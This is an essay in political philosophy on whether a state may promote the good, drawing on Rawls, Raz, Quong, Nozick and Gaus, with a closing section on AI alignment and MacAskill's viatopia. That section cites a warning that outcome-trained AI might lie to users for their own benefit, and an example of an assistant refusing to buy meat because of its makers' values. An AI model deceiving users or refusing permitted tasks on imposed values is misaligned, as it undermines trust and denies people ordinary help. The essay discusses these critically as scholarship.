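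Oakeshott did not expect any state to be purely civil, either. *Michael Oakeshott Goes Fishing* (Callahan, 2025) quotes him as saying that civil and enterprise association are both characteristic of modern European states. Callahan adds that trying to design a purely civil state would be an example of what Oakeshott called rationalism, the attempt to replace practical experience with an abstract scheme. Real states have to raise taxes and run police forces. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, they can also deal with public evils such as epidemics, poverty and pollution without ceasing to be civil. A council could therefore protect trees because they hold up the hillside above everybody's houses, but it would be running an enterprise if it protected them because old forests are sacred.

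### Why agreement would need force

Rawls reaches a similar position from the burdens of judgment. In *Political Liberalism* he lists several besides the difficulty of weighing evidence. People's concepts are vague at the edges. How people weigh considerations also depends on their experiences, which are never quite the same. There are often good moral reasons on both sides of a question, and no society has room for every value, so its members must give some up.

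People can disagree in this way without being stupid or selfish, so better schools and kinder manners will not end the disagreement. Rawls infers that only the oppressive use of state power can keep a whole society agreed on one comprehensive doctrine, meaning a view of what matters across the whole of life. He calls this the fact of oppression. His example is the Inquisition. He thinks its persecution of heretics was no accident, because the medieval church could not have preserved a common faith without it. He says that even a society united around the moral philosophy of Kant or Mill, which he likes better, would need the same kind of force to stay united.

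This is a problem for anyone relying on the weaker kind of guarantee. Suppose every family in the valley now loves the forest. If their grandchildren are free to read, travel and argue, some will come to prefer wheat. The elders can either accept that or start controlling what the grandchildren read. Small religious communities sometimes keep a common faith for centuries without an inquisition, but dissenters can usually leave, which is much harder to arrange for a whole country.

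The fact of oppression does not by itself establish neutrality, however. It concerns agreement, and a state can promote something without everybody agreeing that it is good. Governments run national parks, for example, over the objections of taxpayers who never visit them. To rule out such promotion, Rawls needs his further claim that citizens should not use political power on grounds that others could reasonably reject.

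That claim faces a difficulty, since the burdens of judgment also apply to justice. Two careful people can disagree about inheritance tax for the same reasons that they disagree about God. If reasonable disagreement disqualifies a religion as a basis for law, it seems to disqualify a theory of fair taxation too. Rawls accepts that reasonable citizens will hold different liberal conceptions of justice, and asks them to argue about these in terms of political values they share, such as equal liberty and fair opportunity. This can work if the shared values are rich enough to settle most questions. But it makes his neutrality between conceptions of the good depend on a prior commitment to one family of views about justice.

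### Many communities under one set of rules

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas wants something less demanding than agreement on justice. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argues that our basic interest is in not having to "become implicated, in ends we find repugnant". The philosopher Eric Schliesser, who quotes the passage in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), thinks Kukathas may exaggerate in calling such involvement the worst fate a person can suffer, but agrees that it is very bad. On this view, a woman who thinks logging is sacrilege could live beside loggers, but the council should not make her drive a logging truck.

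It is hard to say how far Kukathas's principle reaches. Taxes make everyone a party to whatever the state does, and pacifists pay for armies. Markets do something similar. Hayek points out that by trading we sometimes help strangers achieve ends we would disapprove of if we knew about them. Kukathas can answer that trade is voluntary, but then his principle is mostly about compulsion. He favours a society of many associations, like islands in an archipelago, with a state that keeps the peace and lets people leave theirs. Some of these associations may be harsh. An adult can perhaps leave, but a child who has never seen another association is poorly placed to choose.

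The American philosopher Robert Nozick turned a similar picture into a theory of utopia in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks the reader to imagine being able to create any world and fill it with any people, who have the same power and can leave for worlds of their own. The reader might start by making himself an emperor with a million adoring servants. The servants would then imagine the same world without the emperor and move there. A world is stable only if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world in which they would rather live. Its members must therefore give each person at least as much as he could get in another world, but not so much that they would be better off without him.

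Nozick thinks the nearest real-world equivalent to this is a framework in which people may found, join and leave communities of any kind. The framework is libertarian, but the communities need not be, so one could hold all its property in common and another could forbid dancing. He lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Hugh Hefner, and doubts that any single society would be best for all of them. Since people are too complicated for anyone to design their ideal society in advance, he would let them try many communities and abandon the ones that fail.

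Nozick also distinguishes three kinds of utopians. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone into their community, missionary utopians would persuade everyone to join, and existential utopians just want it to exist for those who like it. His framework excludes only the imperialistic kind. This works well for someone who wants to live in a forest, but poorly for someone who wants a particular forest to survive whether or not anyone lives in it.

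Scarcity is a bigger problem for applying the model to real life. In the model, a new world costs nothing and takes up no space, but in the valley the forest community and the wheat farmers want the same hundred acres. Nozick recognises that real communities affect their neighbours and that moving between them is costly, but scarcity is more damaging than either. If selling timber makes a community rich, it can buy out the communities that refuse to sell theirs, and the variety he hoped for may shrink without anybody using force.

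### Whether pluralism supports liberty

Rawls relies on disagreement between people, but Isaiah Berlin, in his Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), relied on value pluralism, the view that goods themselves conflict. Berlin thought it important that people be free to choose for themselves, since they will always have to give up some goods for others. He concluded that pluralism, with a measure of freedom from interference, was a "truer and more humane ideal" than organising society around one supreme good.

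The argument's weak point is that freedom from interference is one of the conflicting goods. If no single scale ranks these goods, nothing guarantees that freedom should take priority when it conflicts with solidarity, piety or the preservation of an old forest. Berlin later told an interviewer that he believed in both liberalism and pluralism but did not think they were logically connected.

The British philosopher John Gray used this gap to challenge liberalism in *Isaiah Berlin* (1995) and *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000). He argues that some real goods can exist only in ways of life that liberal freedoms would gradually destroy. For example, a clan might have kept its forest for ten generations and expel anyone who fells a tree. If every heir gained the right to sell his share, both the clan and the forest might be gone within fifty years. A liberal may think the right to sell is worth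 more than what the clan lost, but a pluralist has no common scale on which to show it. Gray concludes that liberalism is one way of life among others, and that different ways of life need a modus vivendi, a set of terms for living together in peace. The terms may vary from place to place and need not be liberal.

George Crowder argued in 1994 that pluralism gives liberalism no support, but he changed his mind in *Liberalism and Value Pluralism* (2002). He argues there that if many goods are real, a society should make room for a wide range of them, and that liberal societies make more room than others. Gray can reply that a world with both liberal and illiberal societies contains a wider range than a world with only liberal ones. Crowder also argues that choosing well between goods that can't be measured on a common scale takes independent judgment, so the state should help its citizens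 become autonomous. This argument is stronger because it explains why a pluralist should care about choice in particular. But a state that teaches autonomy takes sides against lives of obedience and unquestioned faith, so although the argument may rescue liberalism from Gray's challenge, it gives up neutrality.

William Galston's answer in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) stays closer to neutrality. He starts from the idea that anyone who compels other people owes them a justification. If pluralism is true, there is a broad range of decent lives and none is best for everybody, so the usual justification for imposing a way of life, that it is the best one, fails. This leaves a presumption in favour of expressive liberty, roughly the freedom to live by one's own deepest beliefs about what gives life meaning. Galston would extend this presumption to traditional communities that do not value autonomy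 much, provided their members can leave.

Galston's argument works if compelling people needs more justification than leaving them alone. Most readers will accept that premise, but it doesn't follow from pluralism. A ruler who enforces the clan's customs could also say that nobody has shown his way of life to be worse than the alternatives. Pluralism rules out one popular excuse for ruling people by an end, that the end is the single best one. The objection to ruling them this way must rest on something else, such as Rawls's principle about political power or Oakeshott's view of what it is to be free.

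### A future full of paperclips

Writers on the very long-run future have taken up the same dispute. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith considers the fear that AI systems with alien values, such as the paperclip machine nicknamed Clippy, will control what happens to the universe. He thinks people conflate the fear that such a machine would kill them and take their property with the fear that it would then spend the universe's resources on something worthless.

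To separate these, Carlsmith imagines a sect of people who love paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they keep stacks of paperclip boxes in their gardens and garages. By ordinary liberal standards, nobody has any more right to stop them than to stop a stamp collector. Carlsmith calls the wish to stop them a meddling preference, because it concerns what other people do in a space that is properly their own.

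Carlsmith then imagines that the sect succeeds. Its members are cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and their neighbours gain from trading with them. They come to own most of the world's capital without breaking a law or deceiving anybody, and eventually most of the future's resources go into paperclips. Everyone else still has a safe and very large backyard. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he compares opposing the sect to racing another country to settle empty territory, not to fighting off an invader. He does not think preferring joy to paperclips would entitle anyone to attack people who had kept the rules.

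He gives a reason that resembles Rawls's fact of oppression. The more differences in values people accept as grounds for violence, the more violence there will be, unless everybody ends up with the same values. He would extend some of this tolerance to AI systems. If people already share the world with systems that matter morally and respect others' boundaries, he thinks the systems' different values are not enough reason to deny them all influence over it.

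Carlsmith acknowledges that these rules are not perfectly neutral. A liberal will not let people torture children in their own backyards, and somebody has to draw on particular human values to decide where such limits lie. He also says that boundaries may not be enough for even a minimally good future. A world could still have property rights, the rule of law and democratic lawmaking after love, joy, beauty and even consciousness had disappeared. As in his talk, he thinks a good future also needs powerful agents who care about such things.

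This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that good rules will produce a good outcome. Hayek can argue that nobody knows enough to predict what a free society will produce, but in Carlsmith's example everyone can foresee the paperclips, and the rules still give nobody a right to prevent them. Anyone who accepts the rules in that case has to value them for how they make people treat each other, because the results will be terrible.

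### Making laws for people who cannot answer

Schliesser uses Kukathas's worry about repugnant ends against MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which defends longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. MacAskill fears that a narrow set of values might be locked in permanently. He would prefer to remove that risk altogether, but if some lock-in is unavoidable, he wants open-minded and morally exploratory values to prevail. Schliesser objects that MacAskill and his movement are presuming to act as humanity's partial legislator, though neither the living nor the unborn have authorised them to.

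The charge is too strong as it stands. MacAskill made his case in a book, and Schliesser concedes that MacAskill proposes nothing illegal or untoward. Anyone who argues for a constitution or a carbon tax is also trying to shape the lives of people who have not agreed to it, and those people can argue back. The charge has more force against lock-in itself, because people born afterwards could not change anything by arguing. But MacAskill wants to prevent lock-in if he can.

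Schliesser's better point is that accepting deep pluralism means tolerating the closed-minded and the cautious too. An open-minded, exploratory culture suits people who enjoy moral exploration, but many others think they already know how to live and would find it repugnant to help with projects such as human enhancement. Schliesser thinks MacAskill has no political theory that takes these people seriously, and expects them to respond with indignation and then resistance.

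An earlier post, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser 2022), suggested what such a theory should contain. MacAskill admires the Hundred Schools of Thought, an age in ancient China when rival philosophies flourished, and treats it as a model of a culture whose values are not yet fixed. Schliesser points out that historians also call it the Warring States period. Many schools could flourish because no empire was able to choose between them. Schliesser wants longtermists to spend less time on which values should guide the future and more on institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse.

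That advice conflicts with the case for a singleton, since without an empire, states can race each other to fell their forests. Schliesser does not think pluralism needs permanent war, and mentions Max Weber's view that pluralism comes from an advanced division of labour. But he does not say which institutions would keep the many schools without the warring states.

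## The case for a state that promotes the good without compelling it

A council could also decide that old forests are worth having and spend public money on them without punishing anyone who disagrees. It might pay landowners who keep their trees, take schoolchildren for walks in the woods and tax timber from old trees. Perfectionist liberals think a state may do all of this without ruling anyone, as long as people remain free to choose against the result it promotes, so they deny step 3 of the argument about guarantees.

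### Raz's argument from autonomy

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave this position its best-known defence in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Jonathan Quong, who rejects Raz's argument, sets it out in an interview with Marshall, *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*. It goes roughly like this:

1. The aim of all political action is to enable people to pursue good ways of life.
2. Under modern conditions, a central part of a good life is autonomy, which means being at least part author of your own life through a series of free choices.
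3. An autonomous person needs the mental abilities to understand their choices, an adequate range of different options, and independence from other people's coercion and manipulation.
4. Autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good.
5. So the state should support good options and discourage bad ones, for example with subsidies and taxes.
6. But it should not force people into good options, because force damages the independence that autonomy requires.

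Step 3 gives the state a role because people need options to choose from. Even a free man can't choose to be a forester in a valley without trees. Step 4 separates Raz from most other liberals. He thinks a wasted life is no better for having been freely chosen, so the state has no reason to keep worthless options open.

Raz is a value pluralist, so he does not want the state to single out one way of life as the best. A council that followed him might fund both the forest and a farming college. The philosopher Steven Wall, another perfectionist, has proposed a limited kind of neutrality. Under his proposal, if reason cannot rank two ideals that people in a society hold, a state that promotes the good should support both even-handedly (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entry on perfectionism). But Raz also thinks that some ways of life are worthless and degrading, and that the state should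 try to eliminate them or at least make them less common.

Raz wants the state to promote the good without force. In the chapter *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), he combines perfectionism with the harm principle, which allows the law to coerce people only to prevent harm. Prison would stop a man from pursuing a worthless pastime, but it would also stop him from farming, seeing his friends and doing most other things worth doing. Raz thinks we should not take away so many good choices just to prevent a bad one.

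Raz's argument against coercion depends on coercion taking away more than the bad options it targets. Quong imagines a government that can hypnotise people so that they never even consider bad options, such as watching Michael Bay films. This would imprison nobody and remove no good options, yet it would be a profoundly illiberal way to treat people, and Quong doubts that Raz's argument rules it out. *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* similarly concludes that Raz's perfectionism gives him no ground for rejecting coercive morals laws in principle.

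Raz can fairly reply that hypnosis is a clear case of manipulation, and that a person whose mind the government has altered is less the author of even his good choices. Small penalties are harder for Raz to object to. A modest fine for one worthless pastime doesn't alter people's minds and leaves nearly all their options open, so it reduces their autonomy very little. Raz can show that such a fine is usually a bad idea, but he has not shown that it is always wrong.

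### What a grant can do and what only force can do

For many goods, force would not work anyway. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, we cannot compel someone to develop all their capacities or to take part in a valuable relationship; we can only provide conditions that make this more likely. A council could make everyone visit the forest every Sunday, but it could not make them love it. If the council wants people to have good lives among the trees, grants and schooling may be its best tools.

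The trees will stand whether or not anybody loves them, and force can protect them well. Suppose a farmer would earn £600 a year more from an acre of wheat than from an acre of trees. A grant of £700 gives him a reason to keep the trees, but it may fail if the price of wheat doubles, or if he wants his grandfather's fields back and doesn't care about the money. Schooling works more slowly and may change what his children want, but they can grow up to disagree with their teachers. A tax on felling makes the wheat less profitable, and if the council keeps raising it, the tax becomes a ban for anyone who cannot pay. Only a ban enforced by a warden can stop a rich farmer who is determined to plough.

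Suppose a hundred people each own one acre of the forest, and without grants each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the trees. If they decide independently, the chance that all hundred acres survive is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. Grants that raise each owner's chance to 99 per cent would raise the chance of saving the whole forest to about 37 per cent, which is still far from a guarantee. But if keeping ninety acres is enough, the same grants make success almost certain. Gentle measures are therefore much better at reaching a loose target than an exact one, at least while the owners' decisions are independent. They would not be independent if, for example, a jump in the price of wheat tempted all the owners to clear their land at once.

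Philosophers disagree about how well such measures work in practice. George Sher, in *Beyond Neutrality* (1997), is fairly optimistic that a state could use well-chosen incentives to lead most people to better ways of life. Patten thinks people's preferences are hard to change, and that a perfectionist policy is very unlikely to succeed with everyone.

The guarantee is weaker still if the state may promote the good but does not have to. Tahzib (2019) distinguishes the claim that a state may do this from the claim that it must. A council that is free to choose whether to pay for the forest can stop paying next year. A duty to pay would limit that freedom, but somebody would have to enforce it.

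### The attack on neutrality

Perfectionists also argue that neutrality is a mistake. Sher holds that no kind of reason is in principle inadmissible in politics, and that governments have as much right as private individuals to try to promote the good. On his view, if a resident may praise the forest and give money to it, there is no general reason why the council may not. He also argues that neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient for stable cooperation or for preventing the abuse of power; for example, a government can abuse its citizens without having any view about how they should live.

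Richard Arneson, another leading critic, subtitled his *Liberal Neutrality on the Good* "An autopsy". In one of his examples, a state uses a windfall to subsidise opera, so the subsidy costs taxpayers nothing. A defender of neutrality who still thinks the subsidy is wrong has to say whom it wrongs.

One answer is that it fails to respect people who do not care for opera. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes two things that respect might require. The state might have to respect people's ability to reason, in which case it can favour a way of life as long as it gives them good reasons for doing so. A council that published its case for the forest would treat the farmers as people who can follow an argument and change their minds. Or the state might have to respect the views people actually hold. Martha Nussbaum defends this stronger requirement, arguing that such views are deeply bound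 up with people's search for meaning. She thinks that a government that denigrates these views suggests that the people who hold them are worth less than other citizens.

Nussbaum's argument is convincing about religion but much less so about state funding for opera, because someone who mildly prefers musicals does not lose his standing as a citizen when the state funds *Tosca*. It is also unclear which views deserve the respect she calls for. If they must survive serious criticism and new evidence, the state need not be neutral towards many views that people actually hold. Accepting any sincere attempt to find meaning would extend neutrality to nearly everybody, but it would also protect beliefs that owe very little to the reasoning that neutrality was supposed to respect.

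### Who pays for the forest

Patten's reply to the perfectionists relies on fairness instead. A policy meets his standard of neutrality of treatment if it accommodates rival conceptions of the good equally. He explains why this matters with the example of residents who want the local authority to build an expensive lacrosse facility out of general taxes, though it builds nothing comparable for anybody else. Even if everyone started with a fair share of wealth, the lacrosse players would be using the state's power to make others pay for their hobby.

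The principle comes from Rawls, who thought that once a society's basic institutions were just, citizens who wanted extra public goods should pay for them in proportion to how much each would benefit. Patten adds that a special tax on lacrosse would be unfair even if it paid for schools, because it would single out people who love that sport. Both policies deny some people a fair opportunity for what he calls self-determination, the chance to pursue the conception of the good they hold.

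A perfectionist can reply that nobody claims lacrosse is especially good for people. If the council is right about the forest, and its policy persuades the farmers, they will get better lives in return for their taxes. Patten answers that some people will not be persuaded. They will have paid for a benefit they don't want, and their own way of life will become harder as their neighbours leave it. If half the wheat growers turn to forestry, each of the rest must pay twice as much to keep the mill going. Even the opera windfall might hurt people in this way, because musicals could become more expensive and worse as some of their audience moved to opera. The windfall was also public money, which the state could have divided among its citizens.

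This shows that perfectionist policies usually harm someone, but not that the harm is always serious. Patten accepts this. He thinks a small subsidy would be defensible if it saved opera from disappearing, and claims only that the state always has some reason to be neutral. He and Raz might therefore both vote for a cheap grant to save the forest. They would disagree about an expensive one, because Patten counts the burden on the farmers as a reason against it even if the council is right about forests.

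Patten also objects to Raz more directly. Autonomy requires an adequate range of options, but a modern society offers thousands without special support from the state. Raz wrote in a later essay that almost all societies probably have enough acceptable options, though many bar groups such as foreigners and the poor from reaching them. A neutral state can remedy that by ending discrimination and sharing wealth more fairly. In the valley, people who can choose between farming, milling, teaching and moving to the city will still be autonomous if the forest goes. Raz's argument from autonomy therefore gives only weak support for protecting the forest. Its defenders have to rely on the claim that the forest is good, which their neighbours dispute.

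### Whether a grant is an insult

Quong thinks that even a gentle perfectionist state treats its citizens badly. He calls an act paternalistic if it aims to benefit someone and is motivated partly by a low opinion of that person's ability to decide well. He thinks it is normally wrong to treat competent adults this way, though a strong enough reason can justify it. Suppose the council pays people to take up woodland crafts. Quong asks why it needs to, if they already have their fair share of rights and money. That question is hard to answer without saying that they would otherwise choose badly.

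Quong's charge of paternalism is much stronger against a tax on bad films than against protecting the forest, where there are at least two good answers to it. First, everybody in the valley may love the trees and still fail to save them, because no single resident can afford to and each can enjoy the forest without contributing. The council would then be solving a problem of cooperation, and it need not think that anyone has poor judgment. Second, the council may be acting for the sake of the forest or of people not yet born. Some perfectionists believe that parts of the natural world would be valuable even if no human being had ever existed. A policy based on this belief may be unfair to farmers, but it isn't paternalistic, because it does not aim to improve their lives.

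He also calls many subsidies manipulative. If they are, Raz's own concern for independence should rule them out, and Raz must either give up much of his perfectionism or allow more interference than a liberal can accept. The charge is easiest to understand when people have paid for the subsidy themselves. The council takes £100 from a farmer in tax and offers it back if he keeps his trees. This does put pressure on the farmer, but he knows what the council is doing and why, and he can still plough, so the grant is very different from hypnosis. Billingham's *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism* argues more generally that some forms of perfectionism escape Quong's charges of paternalism, manipulation and illegitimacy.

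The charge of illegitimacy concerns the right to give orders. For Raz, one person normally has authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons that apply to him by following her directives than by deciding for himself. Quong agrees that a doctor at the scene of an accident can tell bystanders what to do. But if your aunt is right that you should stop watching sitcom repeats and learn chess, she still has no right to command you, even though you might live better if you obeyed her. Quong concludes that this sort of authority should cover only our duties of justice, such as the bystanders' duty to help the injured. A perfectionist council can avoid most of this difficulty by offering grants instead of ordering people how to live, though it still has to order people to pay the taxes that fund the grants.

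### Why be neutral only about the good

Political liberalism, which Rawls and Quong defend, faces the asymmetry objection. Since the burdens of judgment apply to justice too, critics ask why the state may enforce a disputed view of justice but not a disputed view of the good.

Quong answers it by distinguishing two kinds of disagreement. In a foundational disagreement, the two sides share no premises that could settle the matter. Mike and Sara, for example, disagree about recreational drugs. He argues from the word of God, while she is an atheist who thinks that an act that harms nobody else cannot be wrong. In a justificatory disagreement, the two sides share a standard but disagree about what follows from it. Sara and Tony, for example, disagree about whether the government may force the Catholic Church to ordain women. She puts equal opportunity first and he puts religious freedom first,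 but each can see that the other appeals to something of value.

Quong defines reasonable people as those who accept that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens. They therefore always share a standard when they disagree about justice, but often share none when they disagree about the good. If Sara loses a vote about justice to Tony, she must obey a law based on a value she holds, whereas losing a vote about the good to Mike means obeying a law based on a God she does not believe in.

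Those two defeats do differ, but the difference does not exactly match the one between justice and the good. In *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again*, Fowler and Stemplowska (2014) ask how much the two sides have to share. If they need only share basic values such as freedom and equality, one citizen may appeal to a right to privacy at work that another does not recognise, and the loser must accept the result because the two agree on the basic values and the vote was fair. Mike and Sara could settle a dispute about the good life on the same terms. If instead each side must accept every value the other appeals to, many ordinary arguments about justice no longer count as reasonable.

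Sharing values may not help much, either. Most people on both sides of the abortion debate see some value in a woman's control over her body and some in the life of the foetus. They disagree about how much weight each deserves, which is often what they care about most. Fowler and Stemplowska also point to American constitutional law, where judges share a text and agree on much of what it means. A strict originalist, who reads the text as literally as possible, still thinks a colleague's moral arguments have no more place in interpreting it than in interpreting a hardware manual.

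Almost everyone also shares some judgments about the good. The political theorist Joseph Chan compares two men. John is wise and upright, is talented in music and philosophy, and has a good family and close friends. Mark is a drug addict who gives up everything else for his next high. Chan thinks no reasonable person would deny that John has the better life. Quong might object that a Muslim and a utilitarian will agree about this for different reasons. But they also have different ultimate reasons for believing in fair cooperation, and Quong allows the state to act on that belief.

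Quong can rely on his definition because he aims only to work out how people who accept liberalism's basic ideas should govern themselves, not to justify liberalism to people who reject those ideas. This makes his view consistent, but a perfectionist can respond in the same way. Billingham suggests that perfectionists could build a theory with the same structure as Quong's and address their arguments to a different group of citizens. *A Defence of the Radical Version of the Asymmetry Objection* goes further and argues that reasonable people can disagree even about the commitment to reciprocity behind Quong's idea of legitimate power.

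Quong's answer therefore gives the state a reason not to act on premises that many citizens cannot accept, whether they concern justice or the good. A council could rely on the judgment that friendship is better than addiction, because hardly anyone disputes it. It would be much harder to justify relying on the claim that old trees are sacred, and about as hard to justify relying on a controversial theory of fair taxation.

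### The same dispute over AI systems

Companies that build AI assistants have to decide what their products will encourage people to do. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that most work on aligning AI with human aims has focused on preventing harm. They compare this to psychology, where researchers mainly studied illness for most of the twentieth century before giving much attention to what makes a life go well. They want AI systems to support human flourishing too, including health, meaning, character and close relationships.

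They recognise that such a system could become paternalistic, especially if it steered people by values it kept hidden. So they want users and communities to choose its goals. A user might ask an assistant to help her stick to her long-term plans, or prefer one that simply follows instructions. They call the help she has asked for "consented guidance", and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets her goals. This answers Quong's charge of paternalism better than a council's grant does, because the user has asked for the guidance. But she can consent only to influence she knows about. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, warn that a system trained only to produce good outcomes would learn to lie to people for their own benefit, for example by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it.

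Consent also requires alternatives. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), Steingrüber and Baum consider an assistant that refuses to buy meat because of the values its makers gave it. They argue that a user who can easily switch to another assistant, or go to the butcher himself, is no more coerced than someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. But if that assistant has become the standard way to shop, he may have no practical alternative, and then the people who chose its values are coercing him through it. Steingrüber and Baum suggest making sure that several assistants with different values are always available. This would not help much if every company chose the same values. And because coercion here depends on what alternatives the user has, a company could turn guidance into coercion by driving its competitors out of business, without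 changing its assistant.

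## The case for securing a good position rather than a final state

The valley council could admit that it doesn't know what the valley should look like in two hundred years. It could stop arguing about trees and wheat, and secure a good starting position from which later generations can choose for themselves. A ruler would then have less to prevent than one who had to maintain a particular final state.

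### Viatopia

MacAskill calls such a position viatopia, which he explains as "by way of this place". He means an intermediate stage from which society is likely to reach a near-best future, even if nobody can yet say what that future would be. In his January 2026 Forethought essay, he complains that companies are racing to build superintelligence, yet almost nobody has described a good society that might follow.

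MacAskill rejects two ways of filling this gap. One is utopianism, designing an ideal society and aiming for it. He thinks it has a bad record even apart from the atrocities committed in its name, because the ideal societies of writers from Plato onwards often look dreadful to later readers. Our descendants will probably think the same of ours. The other is to fix urgent problems one at a time, which Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. MacAskill sees a lot to like in this, but thinks it doesn't help rank many huge problems that arrive together. For example, faster AI development might cure diseases sooner, while slower development would give people time to become wiser and better at cooperating.

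MacAskill also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, as *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026). A commenter there, Simon, asked when a piecemeal reformer and a viatopian would act differently, since they want most of the same things. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation MacAskill co-founded, he gave the example of the speed of AI development. A reformer might rush ahead to prevent deaths from disease, while a viatopian might accept a delay to avoid locking in a terrible future. Wiblin replied that if AI might kill everyone soon, that is an urgent problem too. MacAskill answered that a reformer has no way of saying which problem matters more. This is too harsh, because a reformer can compare problems by multiplying the probability of each loss by its size, as insurers do. Viatopia adds more when the harm lies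 far in the future, as with a bad constitution that nobody will be able to amend.

MacAskill borrows Rawls's idea of primary goods to describe what a good position would contain. His "societal primary goods" are things that would benefit a society whatever future its people are aiming for. He suggests material abundance, scientific and technological ability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, gains from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society to steer. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage and help people to reflect on their values, arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time, and make decisions in ways that help people realise what they value. These arrangements should also be hard to overturn. He calls the whole list provisional.

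MacAskill promised further essays on what viatopia would look like in practice. Forethought's page *William MacAskill* lists his articles up to late April 2026 and includes no second essay with "viatopia" in its title, so the interview is the fullest account he has given since. In it, he says the questions matter more than his current answers. Those questions are how widely people should share power, whether AI systems or future generations should have some of it, when a society should make its biggest decisions, and whether it should make them by votes, auctions or something else.

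MacAskill has a firm view on power, a subject that another commenter, David Mathers, had noticed was missing from the essay. MacAskill says that many people who worry about human extinction want one or a few powerful actors to guide everyone through the dangerous period. He doubts that this would lead to a near-best future, though he doesn't think the view is crazy. Any single ruler probably has mistaken moral beliefs, people who rise to the top of dictatorships are often cruel, and a ruler whom nobody contradicts is less likely to reflect well.

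If power is shared, people with different values need some way to get what they want. MacAskill doubts that most of them will come to agree on the right moral view and act on it, so he puts more hope in trade. Suppose one group cares about preserving life on Earth and another wants as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are. The first group could look after the Earth while the second settled distant stars, and each might get 99.99 per cent of what it would get by ruling alone, without anyone having to decide which group was right.

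Trade works only if the groups want different things. MacAskill admits that two groups who both want to fill the stars with happy beings, but disagree about what happiness is, may have little to trade. In the valley, a farmer who would accept any fertile land can make a deal with people who love these particular hundred acres, but two families who regard the same grove as their ancestral ground cannot make one with each other. MacAskill's biggest worry about this kind of society is blackmail, since a group could threaten to do something others find horrible so that they will pay it not to.

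### Finding the way without knowing the destination

Mathers also asked why we should expect to be any better at describing viatopia than utopia. MacAskill's essay suggests an answer with the example of a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do with her life but can still tell that a good education will help. But she can tell because she knows roughly what adults do for a living. It is less obvious that anyone knows enough about possible societies to make the same judgement for a civilisation. Philosophers have had a similar dispute about whether we need a picture of a perfectly just society to improve an unjust one.

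The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that we can compare societies without knowing what a perfect one would be like. As Wiens (2017) explains in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, Sen compares justice to altitude, since we can work out which of two places is higher without knowing anything about the highest point in the landscape. In the same way, we can see that a clean stream is better than a poisoned one without a theory of the perfect valley. Knowing the perfect society wouldn't be enough to rank real ones anyway, because they fall short of it in several respects at once, such as liberty, equality and security, and we can't learn from a description of perfection how to weigh one shortfall against another. Even with a theory of the perfect valley, we wouldn't know whether to clean the stream or mend the school first.

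The philosopher A. John Simmons replied in 2010 that the point of reform is to reach perfect justice, not just to improve on the present. A climber who always walks uphill may end up on a foothill and have to go down again to reach the summit. Reformers who always choose the next improvement may face the same problem, so they need to know what perfect justice would look like.

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the American political philosopher Gerald Gaus worked out when Sen is right and when Simmons is. If the landscape has a single peak, like Mount Fuji, Sen is right, because every step uphill leads towards the top. Simmons's argument requires a rugged landscape with several peaks. Gaus used a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman to explain what makes a landscape rugged. Suppose a society has N institutions, and how well each one works depends on K of the others. If K is zero,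 changing one institution doesn't affect how well the rest work, so similar societies have similar scores and the landscape is smooth. If K is N − 1, every institution depends on every other, and a single change can raise or lower the society's score by almost any amount.

Gaus (2018) gives an example with four institutions, which decide on public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. Markets, officials or democratic votes can run each one, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible societies. With ten institutions there would be 59,049. A market socialist might arrange five of the 81 in the following order, with each society next to those it most resembles.

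| Society | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step away from the ideal | officials | market | officials | market | 60 |
| The present | officials | market | market | market | 50 |
| One step towards the ideal | vote | market | market | market | 40 |
| Two steps towards the ideal | vote | market | officials | market | unknown |
| The ideal | vote | market | vote | vote | 100 |

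Voting on public goods would make the present society more like the ideal, but rich people might control the votes, so its justice score would fall from 50 to 40. Letting officials set incomes would give experts more power, which is not what the socialist ultimately wants, but it might share money more fairly and raise the score to 60. A reformer who accepts only improvements will move from 50 to 60 and stay there, because reaching the ideal, which scores 100, would mean going back through 50 and 40 first.

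An idealist would accept a drop to 40 in the hope of reaching 100. Suppose she reaches 100 with probability p and otherwise gets stuck at 40. Her expected final score is 100p + 40(1 − p), or 40 + 60p, which is more than 60 only if p is greater than one third. This calculation leaves out the years that everyone spends at 40 on the way.

Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice", and thinks it is almost certain to arise in a society with many interdependent institutions. He doubts that the idealist can be confident about p, or about the 100. If she cannot predict how the society two steps away would work, she can hardly predict the ideal, which is less like anything she knows. She will probably change her mind about the ideal as she gets closer. *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) adds the difficulty that people in a homogeneous society can imagine few alternatives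 to it, while people in a diverse society can imagine more but disagree about what they are looking for.

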